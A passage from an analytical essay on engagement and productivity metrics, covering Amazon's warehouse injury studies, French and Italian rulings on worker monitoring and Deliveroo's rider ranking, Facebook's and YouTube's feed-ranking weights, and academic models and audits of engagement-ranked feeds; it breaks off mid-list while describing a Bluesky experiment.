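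When Amazon brought back warnings for slowness in October 2020, it applied them to the slowest 3 per cent of workers, as the team had suggested, but it later returned to 5 per cent.

In 2021 Amazon tried moving pickers to another job for at least a quarter of their shift at one warehouse. Musculoskeletal disorders, such as strained backs and shoulders, fell by half. The picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end of the pilot it was higher than at the start. The evidence is weak because the pilot covered one warehouse for about three months. Still, the result resembles the one at Gap, where steadier shifts seemed to help sales, and it suggests that Amazon might have been able to prevent some injuries without losing much output.

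The following year, the Soteria team proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each robot brought the next set of shelves to a worker. Amazon asked Core AI, a second group made up of economists, engineers and scientists, to check the team's analysis. Core AI found that faster workers had fewer injuries. Those averaging 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those averaging 100. The group suggested that slow workers might simply be more prone to injury, which it called "frailty", and Amazon dropped the proposal.

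The two findings can be reconciled because Core AI compared fast workers with slow ones. It didn't measure what happens when the same person works faster, which is what a worker facing a higher target needs to know. Fast workers may be fitter or more skilled, and people who are already hurt tend to slow down. Core AI acknowledged that it couldn't follow individuals over time and had no data on the rates workers had been told to meet.

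But Soteria's evidence has similar problems. A worker with a sore back may slow down, receive a warning and then report the injury, in which case the warning did not cause it. The pause in discipline also began in March 2020, when the pandemic was changing many other things about the work. Austin Nichols of Core AI later testified that the Soteria team had not properly accounted for other causes.

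Another project, Elderwand, focused on pickers' backs. Its researchers put the upper limit at 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks, but the average picker was doing 2,398. The researchers estimated that each further 100 picks raised the risk of injury by 0.7 to 0.9 per cent, and proposed software that would make people take a break if they went too fast.

According to the Senate HELP Committee, the researchers expected the limit to reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1 per cent. This is probably too high. Cutting picks from 2,398 to 1,940 is also a reduction of 19.1 per cent, so the figure seems to be based on the assumption that risk falls in proportion to picks. The researchers' own estimate for each 100 picks implies a reduction in risk of only 3 or 4 per cent.

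### Amazon's reply and the Washington ruling

Amazon calls the Senate report selective and outdated. It says that it never used the Soteria paper, which its economists judged flawed, and that the Elderwand pilot showed that forced breaks were ineffective. But an Amazon witness testified that the Elderwand software had failed to enforce the limit, which leaves open whether the limit would have prevented injuries. The project's own document had warned that the trial would be too small to measure that.

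The company also cites adjustable workstations and algorithms that direct workers to shelves between shoulder and mid-thigh height. It says these reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by 5 per cent on average. It notes that the 135 people interviewed were less than 0.02 per cent of its American front-line workforce.

Its main argument is that injuries fell over five years while deliveries became faster, which would be odd if speed caused injuries. But Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers, not to pushing people harder. If that is right, delivery times are a poor measure of how fast warehouse employees worked, and the trend isn't evidence that a higher work rate is safe.

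The Washington ruling is a better argument. State regulators had found a link between pace and injuries similar to Soteria's, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024), and had cited the company for ergonomic hazards. By Amazon's account, a judge heard six weeks of testimony, including criticism of Soteria, and threw out the citations because the state had not proved that the pace of work was hazardous. The decision survived an appeal. It doesn't prove that the pace was safe, but the case was the fullest public test of the evidence.

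### The French case

In France the dispute was about surveillance. The data-protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in December 2023 under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* lists three indicators that it considered illegal:

- "stow machine gun", which flagged an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one
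- "idle time", which flagged a scanner unused for ten minutes or more
- "latency under ten minutes", which flagged shorter gaps, such as those just before and after a break

The system also flagged people for going too fast, through the "stow machine gun" measure, on the theory that hurried scanning causes mistakes. Amazon argued that it had a legitimate interest in all three measures, a ground on which the GDPR lets a company use personal data without consent. The Record reported that the CNIL disagreed because it found the monitoring excessive. The CNIL also objected that Amazon kept every worker's figures for 31 days, when live data and something like weekly totals would have been enough to run the warehouse.

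Amazon said it would switch off the alert for fast scanning and raise the idle-time threshold to 30 minutes, according to SecurityWeek. It also appealed, and in December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ruled that all three indicators were lawful, PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports. The judges reasoned that the scanning alert was meant to catch errors and did not set a work speed, that the idle-time alert ignored pauses of ten minutes or less, and that the latency indicator covered only the minutes around breaks. They agreed with the regulator that Amazon had no good reason to keep all the data for 31 days, and reduced the fine to €15 million. The ruling limits how long Amazon may store its scores, but the court was not asked whether the expected work rates were safe.

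### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

Deliveroo's Italian riders could book work sessions in advance through an app. Three local trade unions sued the company in December 2019, and the court order, Tribunale di Bologna (2021), records their description of the system. Every Sunday, riders received a message with the time they could start booking sessions for the following week. Those with the best scores could start booking on Monday at 11:00, and the others had to wait until 15:00 or 17:00, when many sessions were already taken.

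The score had two parts. Reliability reflected how often a rider had turned up for booked sessions over the previous 14 days, and participation reflected work at peak times, as Fava (2021), in *L'ordinanza del Tribunale di Bologna in merito alla possibile discriminatorietà dell'algoritmo*, explains. To count as present, riders had to log in inside the delivery zone within 15 minutes of the start. In simplified form:

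reliability = booked sessions attended ÷ booked sessions

A rider who books ten sessions and misses one scores 90 per cent, whether she overslept, had a fever or was on strike. A lower score could then keep her scores down, because if she can't book until 17:00, she may find no busy evening sessions left and have little chance to improve her participation score.

Deliveroo disputed much of this. It said that booking was optional, that riders could cancel up to the start of a session without affecting their scores, and that they were always free not to work. It also said that "Frank", its algorithm for assigning orders, had nothing to do with the ranking. However, the Marco Biagi Foundation's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020) calls Frank discriminatory in its headline. Deliveroo had dropped the ranking on 2 November 2020 and asked the court to end the case, but the judge refused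 because the unions also wanted a finding of discrimination and damages.

The judge held that Italian anti-discrimination law protected riders whatever their contracts called them. At the end of December 2020, she found that the ranking had discriminated indirectly, meaning that it applied a rule that looked neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage. According to the summary of the ruling in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy*, the company had treated all absences alike, although the law protects some reasons for not working, including sickness and strikes. The order did not forbid companies from scoring reliability in itself.

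A company could excuse protected absences, much as the Amazon manager excused 14 minutes of walking. But it would have to ask riders whether they were ill or on strike, and many would rather not tell the company that decides how much work they get. Deliveroo avoided the problem by letting all riders book shifts at the same time.

### Quota laws and the Platform Work Directive

By December 2024, four American states had passed laws that make warehouse employers tell workers about any quotas and the penalties for missing them, according to the Senate HELP Committee. California's law, in force since 2022, also bans quotas that would prevent workers from taking breaks or using the toilet. The state fined Amazon nearly $6 million in 2024, and Amazon replied that it had no fixed quotas. The disagreement matters because a company that ranks workers against each other can't tell them in advance what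 number will keep them out of the slowest 5 per cent, since that depends on how fast their colleagues work.

A federal bill, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, would apply similar rules nationwide. Senator Edward Markey and three other senators introduced it in May 2024, and a bipartisan version followed in September (Office of Senator Edward Markey, *Senator Markey Statement on Senate HELP Committee Report on Working Conditions*, 2024). The bill would also require federal regulators to set an ergonomics standard, which would address injuries more directly than disclosure does, because workers who know their quota still have to meet it.

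The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who work through platforms such as Deliveroo. It requires platforms to explain their automated monitoring and decisions, to have people oversee them, and to have a human make any decision to close a worker's account. It also forbids platforms to use these systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive does not cover most warehouse staff, because they work for an ordinary employer.

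## How YouTube and Facebook replaced their first metrics

Amazon and Deliveroo used software to score the people doing the work. YouTube and Facebook score videos and posts based on what their users do, and use the scores to help decide what those users see next. Both companies started with simple measures of behaviour, came to doubt them, and replaced them.

Stray and colleagues recount that early recommender systems often measured success by clicks and tended to show people whatever they were most likely to click on, which rewarded catchy titles regardless of the content. Companies then looked for signals that were harder to manipulate. Yahoo and Facebook began to use dwell time, which is how long someone stays on a page before returning to the list, and Facebook also compared how often people clicked on a post with how often they shared it. Later, Facebook trained models on hand-labelled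 examples of clickbait. Switching from clicks to time spent in an app may reduce clickbait but make the app more addictive.

### How a feed is ranked

Facebook's software scores every post in a user's feed each time the user refreshes it. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on leaked documents, describes a single score that combines many weighted factors. The software uses the method outlined earlier for clicks and ratings, with more terms. It predicts the chance that the user will take each of several actions on a post, multiplies each chance by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total.

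As a formula:

score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reaction) + *w*₃ × P(comment) + …

P(like) is the predicted chance of a like, between 0 and 1. A reaction is one of the emoji that Facebook added beside the like button, such as "love", "wow" and "angry". Some factors have negative weights. Facebook has said its software can use more than 10,000 signals to make the predictions. The leaked documents mention signals such as whether a video is live and how strong the user's internet connection is.

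For an invented example, suppose that a user's cousin has posted holiday photos and a political page has posted an insult about its opponents. The software makes these predictions:

| Post | Like | Reaction | Comment | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 5, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photos | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Political insult | 5% | 4% | 3% | 0.12 | 1.15 |

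If every action counts the same, the photos score much higher than the insult. The last column uses the weights Facebook adopted in 2018, which give the insult nearly twice the photos' score. With a reaction worth five likes, the insult ranks higher once a comment is worth more than 2.5 likes. The predictions are the same in both cases, and the formula has no term for politics or anger. It gives 30 points to any comment, whether somebody is congratulating the cousin or calling a stranger a traitor.

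### YouTube's billion hours

In 2011, a YouTube team was building the system that suggests what to watch next. It could have greatly increased views, but Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive, doubted that views were the right thing to increase. He emailed YouTube's leaders with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time." Stray takes the story from John Doerr's *Measure What Matters*, a 2017 book that includes interviews with Goodrow and YouTube's chief executive.

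Goodrow reasoned that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. Watch time does address one weakness of counting views, because a video with a misleading title gets a view even if the person leaves after five seconds. But people also watch things they later wish they hadn't. Stray cites television research finding that people with incomplete self-control watch more than they think is good for them and are less happy as a result.

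YouTube's managers set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, and its engineers spent years looking for changes that might add as little as 0.2 per cent to watch time. In 2016 they found about 150. Even if each had added only 0.2 per cent, together they would have raised watch time by about 35 per cent (1.002¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1.35).

YouTube accepted some loss of watch time when it stopped recommending what Goodrow called trashy, tabloid-style videos, such as "World's Worst Parents", whose preview image showed a baby in a cooking pot. After three weeks, watch time was down by half a per cent, more than twice the smallest gains its engineers were trying to make. After three months, it had recovered and risen further. Goodrow attributed this to people looking for more satisfying videos once the gruesome ones were harder to find.

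If he is right, a team that judged the change by its first three weeks would have reversed it and believed that the data supported the decision. But this is one executive's account of one change, told for a book about the merits of measurable goals. Without the underlying figures, it's hard to say how much of the recovery came from the change rather than from whatever else was happening on YouTube at the time. The story is a good argument for running longer tests, but weaker evidence that sites generally recover what they lose by removing bad content.

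### Satisfaction surveys

In 2015, YouTube began surveying viewers on whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations, and it used the answers to adjust the system. Google later explained that YouTube did this because a person who watches for longer isn't necessarily having a positive experience.

A 2019 paper by YouTube researchers, which Stray quotes, describes two groups of objectives in the ranking system. Engagement objectives include clicks and how much of a recommended video people watch, while satisfaction objectives include likes and ratings of the recommendation. Keeping the groups separate lets the company notice when they conflict, for example when people watch a video to the end and then give it one star.

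The boundary between stated preferences and recorded behaviour is blurry, because pressing "like" is both, and Facebook counts it as an interaction. A rating is closer to a stated preference, because the viewer is answering a question about the recommendation, but it still has the weaknesses discussed earlier.

Stray also criticises YouTube for never explaining why satisfaction is a good proxy for anything broader. The company has spoken of "responsibility" and "positive" experiences without saying what it hopes to achieve or publishing the results. These accounts date from 2017 to 2019, and a platform can change its weights at any time, so they are better evidence of how YouTube replaced a metric than of what it maximises now.

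Another common worry is that recommendations radicalise viewers. Stray lists radicalisation into violence among the possible effects of watching YouTube, alongside learning useful skills and seeing worthwhile art, but does not estimate how often it happens. The surveys don't help, because somebody who is coming round to an extreme view may rate the videos highly. Counting how many extremist videos people watch isn't enough either, because they can also find them by searching, subscribing to a channel or following a link from another site. Researchers have to show that recommendations lead people to watch more of this material than they would have found for themselves.

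### Facebook's case for "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook explained its change more explicitly. In December 2017, its researchers Ginsberg and Burke published a post concluding that whether social media is bad for people depends on how they use it. They wrote that talking with people they care about can be good for users, while passively scrolling through other people's lives may make them feel worse. The post cited a review by Verduyn and colleagues, which linked passive use to envy and active use to a sense of connection.

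The following month Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that product teams would change their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. He said he expected time spent and some measures of engagement to fall. Facebook told investors that it would count interactions, on or off the platform, that people themselves reported as meaningful. For years it had been asking a panel of thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen. According to Stray's reconstruction, a model then predicted whether a given post would lead a given user to have such an interaction, and the feed ranked posts partly by that prediction.

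Facebook had already started with video, which Zuckerberg considered a passive experience. In the last quarter of 2017, it changed its video recommendations and made other quality changes, which it estimated had reduced time spent on Facebook by roughly 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day. That implies a total of about a billion hours a day, the same as YouTube's target. The fall is good evidence that Facebook was willing to give up some viewing time, but it doesn't measure the effect of the new feed formula, which Zuckerberg only announced in January.

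The research compared ways of using social media and found that talking to friends was better than silently scrolling, but it didn't test a feed that rewards posts for getting comments. Arguing with a stranger under a news story is also active use, and a formula that counts comments will reward it. Stray noted in 2020 that the link between Facebook's metric and well-being was theoretical, and that the company had not published any results.

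### What the leaked documents showed

In 2021, journalists obtained a large collection of Facebook's internal documents. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, describes the point system behind the new metric. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor based on how close the two people were. A significant comment from someone who wasn't a friend might count for only 0.3 to 0.5 of the full amount, which was still nine to fifteen points.

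According to a report carried by the Californian television station KEYT, Facebook based these numbers on experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, using the results to predict how many more original posts people would then write. So a comment was worth many times as much as a like at least partly because comments were better at keeping people posting. Facebook did not get the numbers by asking people which interactions meant most to them.

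Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook had fallen through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave altogether. Hagey and Horwitz call this concern the company's less publicised motive for the change. By that standard, the change worked. Tests in August 2018 showed that time spent had fallen, as Zuckerberg predicted, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

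When Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. His example was a BuzzFeed list of 21 things that white people supposedly say. Users shared it 13,000 times and left 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's videos and articles about animals and self-care struggled to find an audience. Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining, because BuzzFeed had lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of that year, but Facebook's data scientists took up his complaint. They wrote that Facebook's approach had had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually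 common among reshared posts.

Political parties told Facebook much the same thing. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 per cent negative to 80 per cent negative because of the algorithm. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and said they tried to avoid such attacks but ended up using them because they worked. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

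A party that has run nasty campaigns has an obvious reason to blame Facebook, and the 80 per cent is its own estimate. Even so, parties in several countries described the same incentive, and it is the one we would expect the formula to create. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on political Facebook pages in Spain rose by 43 per cent in the fifteen months after clashes over Catalan separatism, though the clashes could account for much of the rise.

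Facebook's decision to reward comments is a better example of Goodhart's law than the shop rosters were. A comment may once have been a fair sign that a post had started a worthwhile conversation. Once Facebook began to reward comments, publishers and political parties designed posts to attract them, and comments became a less reliable sign.

### Which fixes Facebook adopted

Facebook's staff proposed many repairs over the next three years. Hagey and Horwitz and Merrill and Oremus between them report what became of these:

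| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Cut emoji reactions from five likes to four | Adopted in 2018 |
| Demote posts with an unusual share of "angry" reactions | Adopted in April 2019, with unknown effect |
| Give safer emoji more weight than "angry", "wow" and "haha" worldwide | Refused at the last minute |
| Stop rewarding predicted chains of reshares on civic and health posts | Adopted in spring 2020 |
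| Do the same for all posts | Refused in 2020 if it would reduce engagement |
| Cut all reactions to 1.5 likes | Adopted in 2020 |
| Count "angry" as zero, and "love" and "sad" as two likes | Adopted in September 2020 |
| Cap the weight of live video at 60 instead of 600 | Adopted after the Capitol riot of January 2021 |

The reshare term was probably the most important of these for news and politics. Facebook's metric favoured interactions between friends, so a user's like on a newspaper's post counted for little. The post could still score highly if the software predicted that the user would reshare it and that friends would then comment on it or reshare it again. Staff called this "downstream" interaction. A post that people reshare to complain about it scores very well on this measure.

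In early tests, reducing the term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, briefed Zuckerberg on extending the change. She reported afterwards that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the company's abbreviation for meaningful social interactions. He would accept a repair to the metric only if it didn't noticeably lower the metric, a condition that rules out most repairs to a metric that rewards the wrong things.

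Facebook made exceptions for countries it considered at risk, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. According to a leaked internal planning note, it made sense to drop the term for all posts there because the software that recognised civic content missed much of it in many of those countries, so a fix limited to civic posts wouldn't reach far enough.

From 2017, Facebook's software counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes, while the company told the news site Mashable that it was weighting reactions only a little more than likes. It reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort than tapping "like" and so shows a stronger response. One employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts containing misinformation or low-quality news.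 Zuckerberg had at one point encouraged users to express dislike with "angry", which would have led the software to show them more of what they disliked.

When Facebook finally reduced the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and they were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off, but that may be a little too simple, because Facebook made other changes too. It raised the weights of "love" and "sad" at the same time, and it also stopped counting one-character comments, which users had been posting to push things up the feed and which had each counted as much as 15 likes. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement. Still, the result suggests that executives had overestimated how much this fix would reduce activity.

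"Love" had far more total influence on the feed than "angry" because people used it 25 to 30 times as often, as a critic at the libertarian Cato Institute pointed out. In a 2020 document, "angry" accounted for 429 million clicks a week, against 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, the angry clicks total only 2.1 billion points. But the feed ranks individual posts, and the angry clicks were concentrated on the posts that most worried Facebook's staff. Comments probably mattered more than either emoji. In the invented example, the political insult stays ahead of the holiday photos, by 0.95 to 0.50, even with the reaction weight set to zero.

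Besides changing the weights, Facebook could demote a post that its software classified as harmful by halving the post's score. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion. Demotion failed on these posts, which were spreading the most, because half a billion was still enough to put them at the top of the feed.

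### Facebook's reply

Facebook disputed the conclusions more than the numbers. Its spokesman Andy Stone said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president of engineering, said people find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook employed an integrity team to find and reduce the damage. A spokeswoman said the metric was still meant to encourage conversations between family and friends.

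Nick Clegg, then vice-president of global affairs, responded more angrily in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021). He accepted that it was legitimate to hold the company to account, but said the newspaper's series contained deliberate mischaracterisations and attributed false motives to Facebook's leaders. The company also mentioned new tests to reduce political content, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. These tests gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

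Stone's point is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Facebook invented political hatred, but hardly any of the documents contain that claim. Facebook's researchers said that the new weights had made public content on the platform worse, and in his explanation Backstrom comes close to agreeing with them about politics.

### Why rewarding shares can favour extreme posts

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, offer a mathematical account of how this could happen without anybody intending it. In their model, people want to know some fact about the world, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person starts with an opinion, and each news item takes a position. Both are scattered around the truth in a bell curve. The platform ranks items by popularity:

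popularity = clicks + η × highlights

A highlight is a like, share or other endorsement, and η is the weight the platform gives it. People are more likely to click on items near the top, and most prefer items from their own side. Having read an item, they may highlight it, but only if it lies within half a standard deviation of their own opinion. The crucial assumption is that people with more extreme opinions highlight more. In the simplest version, the chance that someone is the kind of person who highlights at all is

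1 − e^(−*d*²/2)

where *d* is their distance from the centre in standard deviations. That gives 12 per cent at half a standard deviation, 39 per cent at one and 86 per cent at two. Very extreme people are rare, however. Multiplying the chance by the number of people at each distance shows that most highlights come from people about 1.2 standard deviations from the centre on either side, with a dip in the middle where most of the population is.

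Suppose 100 people read a central item and another 100 read a more extreme one, and the central item gets 10 highlights while the extreme one gets 30. If η is 0, the items are equally popular. If η is 5, the extreme one leads by 250 to 150 and moves up the page, so more people click on it and some of them highlight it too. As η rises, the single peak of clicks around the truth splits into two peaks further out. Engagement increases, and so do polarisation (the gap between what the two sides read) and misinformation (the average distance between what people read and the truth).

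The result reverses if people of all opinions are equally likely to highlight. Since most people are near the centre, a higher η pushes accurate items up, and both the platform and its users benefit. Germano and colleagues think this may describe restaurant reviews or film recommendations, where a count of likes combines what many people know. For politics they rely on a 2015 study of more than 10 million American Facebook users by Bakshy and colleagues, which found that people at the two ideological extremes shared a disproportionate amount of the political and other serious news, but not of the sport and entertainment. The same weight might therefore be harmless for one subject and damaging for another, which is an argument for treating politics separately, as Facebook eventually did.

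The main weakness is that the model places the truth in the middle of opinion, so in the model extreme items are always inaccurate and an unpopular view can never turn out to be right. The conclusion about polarisation depends less on this assumption than the one about misinformation does.

Germano and colleagues also propose a tax on highlights. The platform would maximise engagement minus a charge for each highlight, so it would choose a lower η without a regulator having to decide which posts are false.

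### Survey evidence from Italy and the United States

The 2018 change amounts to a sudden increase in η, so Germano and colleagues looked for its effects in opinion surveys. They compared how answers changed over the same period among people who were exposed to Facebook and people who weren't.

The Italian data came from 26,558 interviews by the polling company Ipsos between June 2017 and June 2018. Before the change, 36 per cent of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate range of centre-left to centre-right. Afterwards, that share rose by 4.6 percentage points more among people who used the internet to form political opinions than among people who didn't. Affective polarisation, meaning warmth towards one's own party and hostility towards others, also rose more among the internet users. The estimates in the paper's table imply that this rise was about 0.12 of a standard deviation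 (0.067 ÷ 0.57). The paper's text gives it as "around 0.9 of a standard deviation", which would be enormous and may be a slip for one-ninth.

The survey had no question about Facebook, so internet use serves as a proxy. It is a reasonable one, because nearly 80 per cent of Italian internet users were on Facebook, but it also captures everything else they read online. Another problem is Italy's general election in March 2018, which could have affected internet users more than others. The effect becomes statistically clear only from the third month after the change. Leaving out January to March makes the estimates larger, if anything, but the remaining months come after the election, so this doesn't rule out an effect of the election.

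The American data come from six Pew Research Center surveys that do identify Facebook users, conducted between January 2016 and July 2019 with 11,234 responses. Before the change, 19 per cent of respondents called themselves very liberal or very conservative. Afterwards, that share rose by an estimated 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for. The lowest estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standards.

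In the version with the most controls, Facebook users were about 5 points less likely than others to hold such views before 2018 and about 2 points more likely afterwards. If moderate people were leaving Facebook for other platforms during those years, the figures would show the same pattern even if nobody had changed their mind. Adjusting for age, education, religion and similar characteristics reduces this problem but can't remove it.

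The results of the two surveys are consistent with each other and with what Facebook's own staff reported. They are only suggestive evidence that the new weights pushed some people away from the political centre. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that randomised experiments on Facebook in 2020 changed what people saw without significantly changing their political attitudes, but suggest that three months may have been too short to see an effect.

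### How different the two replacements were

YouTube and Facebook had similar doubts about passive viewing and announced similar remedies. YouTube added viewers' own reports of satisfaction to its objectives. Facebook spoke of interactions that people reported as meaningful, but its leaked formula gave points for comments, messages, reshares and emoji. These are all engagement by the definition used here, so Facebook had changed which kinds of engagement it counted and how much weight it gave each.

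The two companies did differ, but Facebook also used surveys. It had its panel, and Gizmodo's list of leaked documents includes a title about evaluating changes to the metric with a survey about comments. The difference seems to be in how the companies used the answers. Facebook's surveys helped staff check the metric, but the company kept using it despite disappointing survey results in 2018. The metric's weights came, at least in part, from experiments on what made people post.

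There is less evidence about YouTube. The 2019 paper is good evidence that satisfaction was among the system's objectives, but the published accounts don't give its weight relative to watch time, which may have been too small to change much. Some of what YouTube called satisfaction was also a tap on a "like" button, the same action that earned one point at Facebook.

The evidence about Facebook comes from internal arguments that became public against the company's wishes, while the evidence about YouTube comes mostly from its own executives and engineers.

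## Experiments comparing engagement-ranked feeds with other feeds

Academics have run their own experiments comparing feeds ranked by predicted engagement with other feeds, mostly on Twitter (renamed X in July 2023). There is strong evidence that ranking changes what users see, moderate evidence that it changes how they feel while reading, and weak evidence that it changes their attitudes for long. An experiment can support one of these claims without settling the others, though people often conflate them.

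### Why more use can mean less benefit

Revealed preferences are what people's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preferences are what they say they want. A feed ranked by engagement relies on revealed preferences. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this can go wrong even if the platform's only aim is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

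In their model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if it likes an item, the user moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The reflective self gets a say only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. It also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing how these sessions tend to go. Four quantities determine what happens:

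- *v*, the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested
- *W*, what the user could have gained by spending that time on something else
- *q*, the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more
- *p*, the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness"

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that it gets nothing more from the feed, but the user goes on for as long as the impulsive self is hooked. This lasts for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs the user *W* in lost time. So:

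items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self keeps the user away. For an invented example, let *v* be 2, *W* be 1 and *q* be 0.8, so that the user wants five items and gains 1 from each:

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
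| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that maximises items viewed will choose a chance of 5/6. The user then views twice as much as with no hooks and gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can vary only moreishness, engagement always peaks where the user's benefit is zero. Making the feed any more moreish causes the user to quit, which may be why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often heavy users.

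Longer sessions can also be a good sign. Suppose nothing hooks the impulsive self, but the posts get more interesting, so *q* rises to 0.9. The user again views ten items but now gains 10. A platform that records only session length can't distinguish these ten items from the ten that were worth nothing.

The two effects can also occur together, because content that is hard to put down is sometimes better. If the value of each item in the example is 2 + 0.8*p* instead of 2, the benefit rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 1/2. It then falls to zero at a *p* of about 0.9, when the user views between 13 and 14 items. So benefit rises with engagement up to a point, but the viewing figures don't show where that point is.

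The model shows that engagement can mislead a well-meaning company, but not how often it does. It also assumes that people's reflective preferences are their true ones. Someone who says they want documentaries but watches cat videos may like cat videos more than they admit. To learn more, researchers have to show people the posts that a real ranking picks and ask about them.

### What engagement ranking puts in a feed

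Angry posts could fill a feed simply because the user follows angry people. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter that accounts for this. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed, as a reverse-chronological feed would have shown them. Participants then answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed in random order.

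The tweets that Twitter's ranking chose expressed more anger than those in the reverse-chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger scores followed a bell curve, that difference would move a tweet from the middle of the reverse-chronological feed to about the 68th percentile. Partisanship and hostility towards the reader's political opponents, or "out-group", were each 0.24 standard deviations higher. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Results were similar when the language model GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tweets.

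The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered only the top ten tweets in each feed. The comparison may also understate the effect of ranking, because people often follow accounts they found through the ranked feed, and tweets from those accounts then appear in the reverse-chronological feed too.

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* to see which accounts gained from engagement-based ranking, using equal numbers of left- and right-leaning participants. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in the reverse-chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 participants and in the engagement-based feeds of 179. The New York Times and the Associated Press were among the four most widely shown accounts in the reverse-chronological feeds, but neither made the top ten in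 the engagement-based feeds.

Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning ones, but the difference disappeared when Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it. These are correlations, but they fit a formula that rewards provocation and has no term for politics. Such a formula wouldn't make the outcome politically neutral, since Musk, who owns the platform, chooses which accounts to reply to.

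The pattern was similar on X that summer. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the first 100 posts in each type of feed for several hundred users. Posts from news organisations made up 27 per cent of the reverse-chronological feed and 11 per cent of the algorithmic one; for posts from political activists, the shares were 22 and 27 per cent. The algorithmic feed also contained more conservative posts.

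On X, researchers have to study a ranking that somebody else designed. Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets anyone build a feed, so William Brady and colleagues wrote their own. Their experiment appeared in Nature in 2026. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly assigned 2,000 users, all Democrats or Republicans, to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election:

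- an engagement-based feed, modelled on those of large platforms such as X
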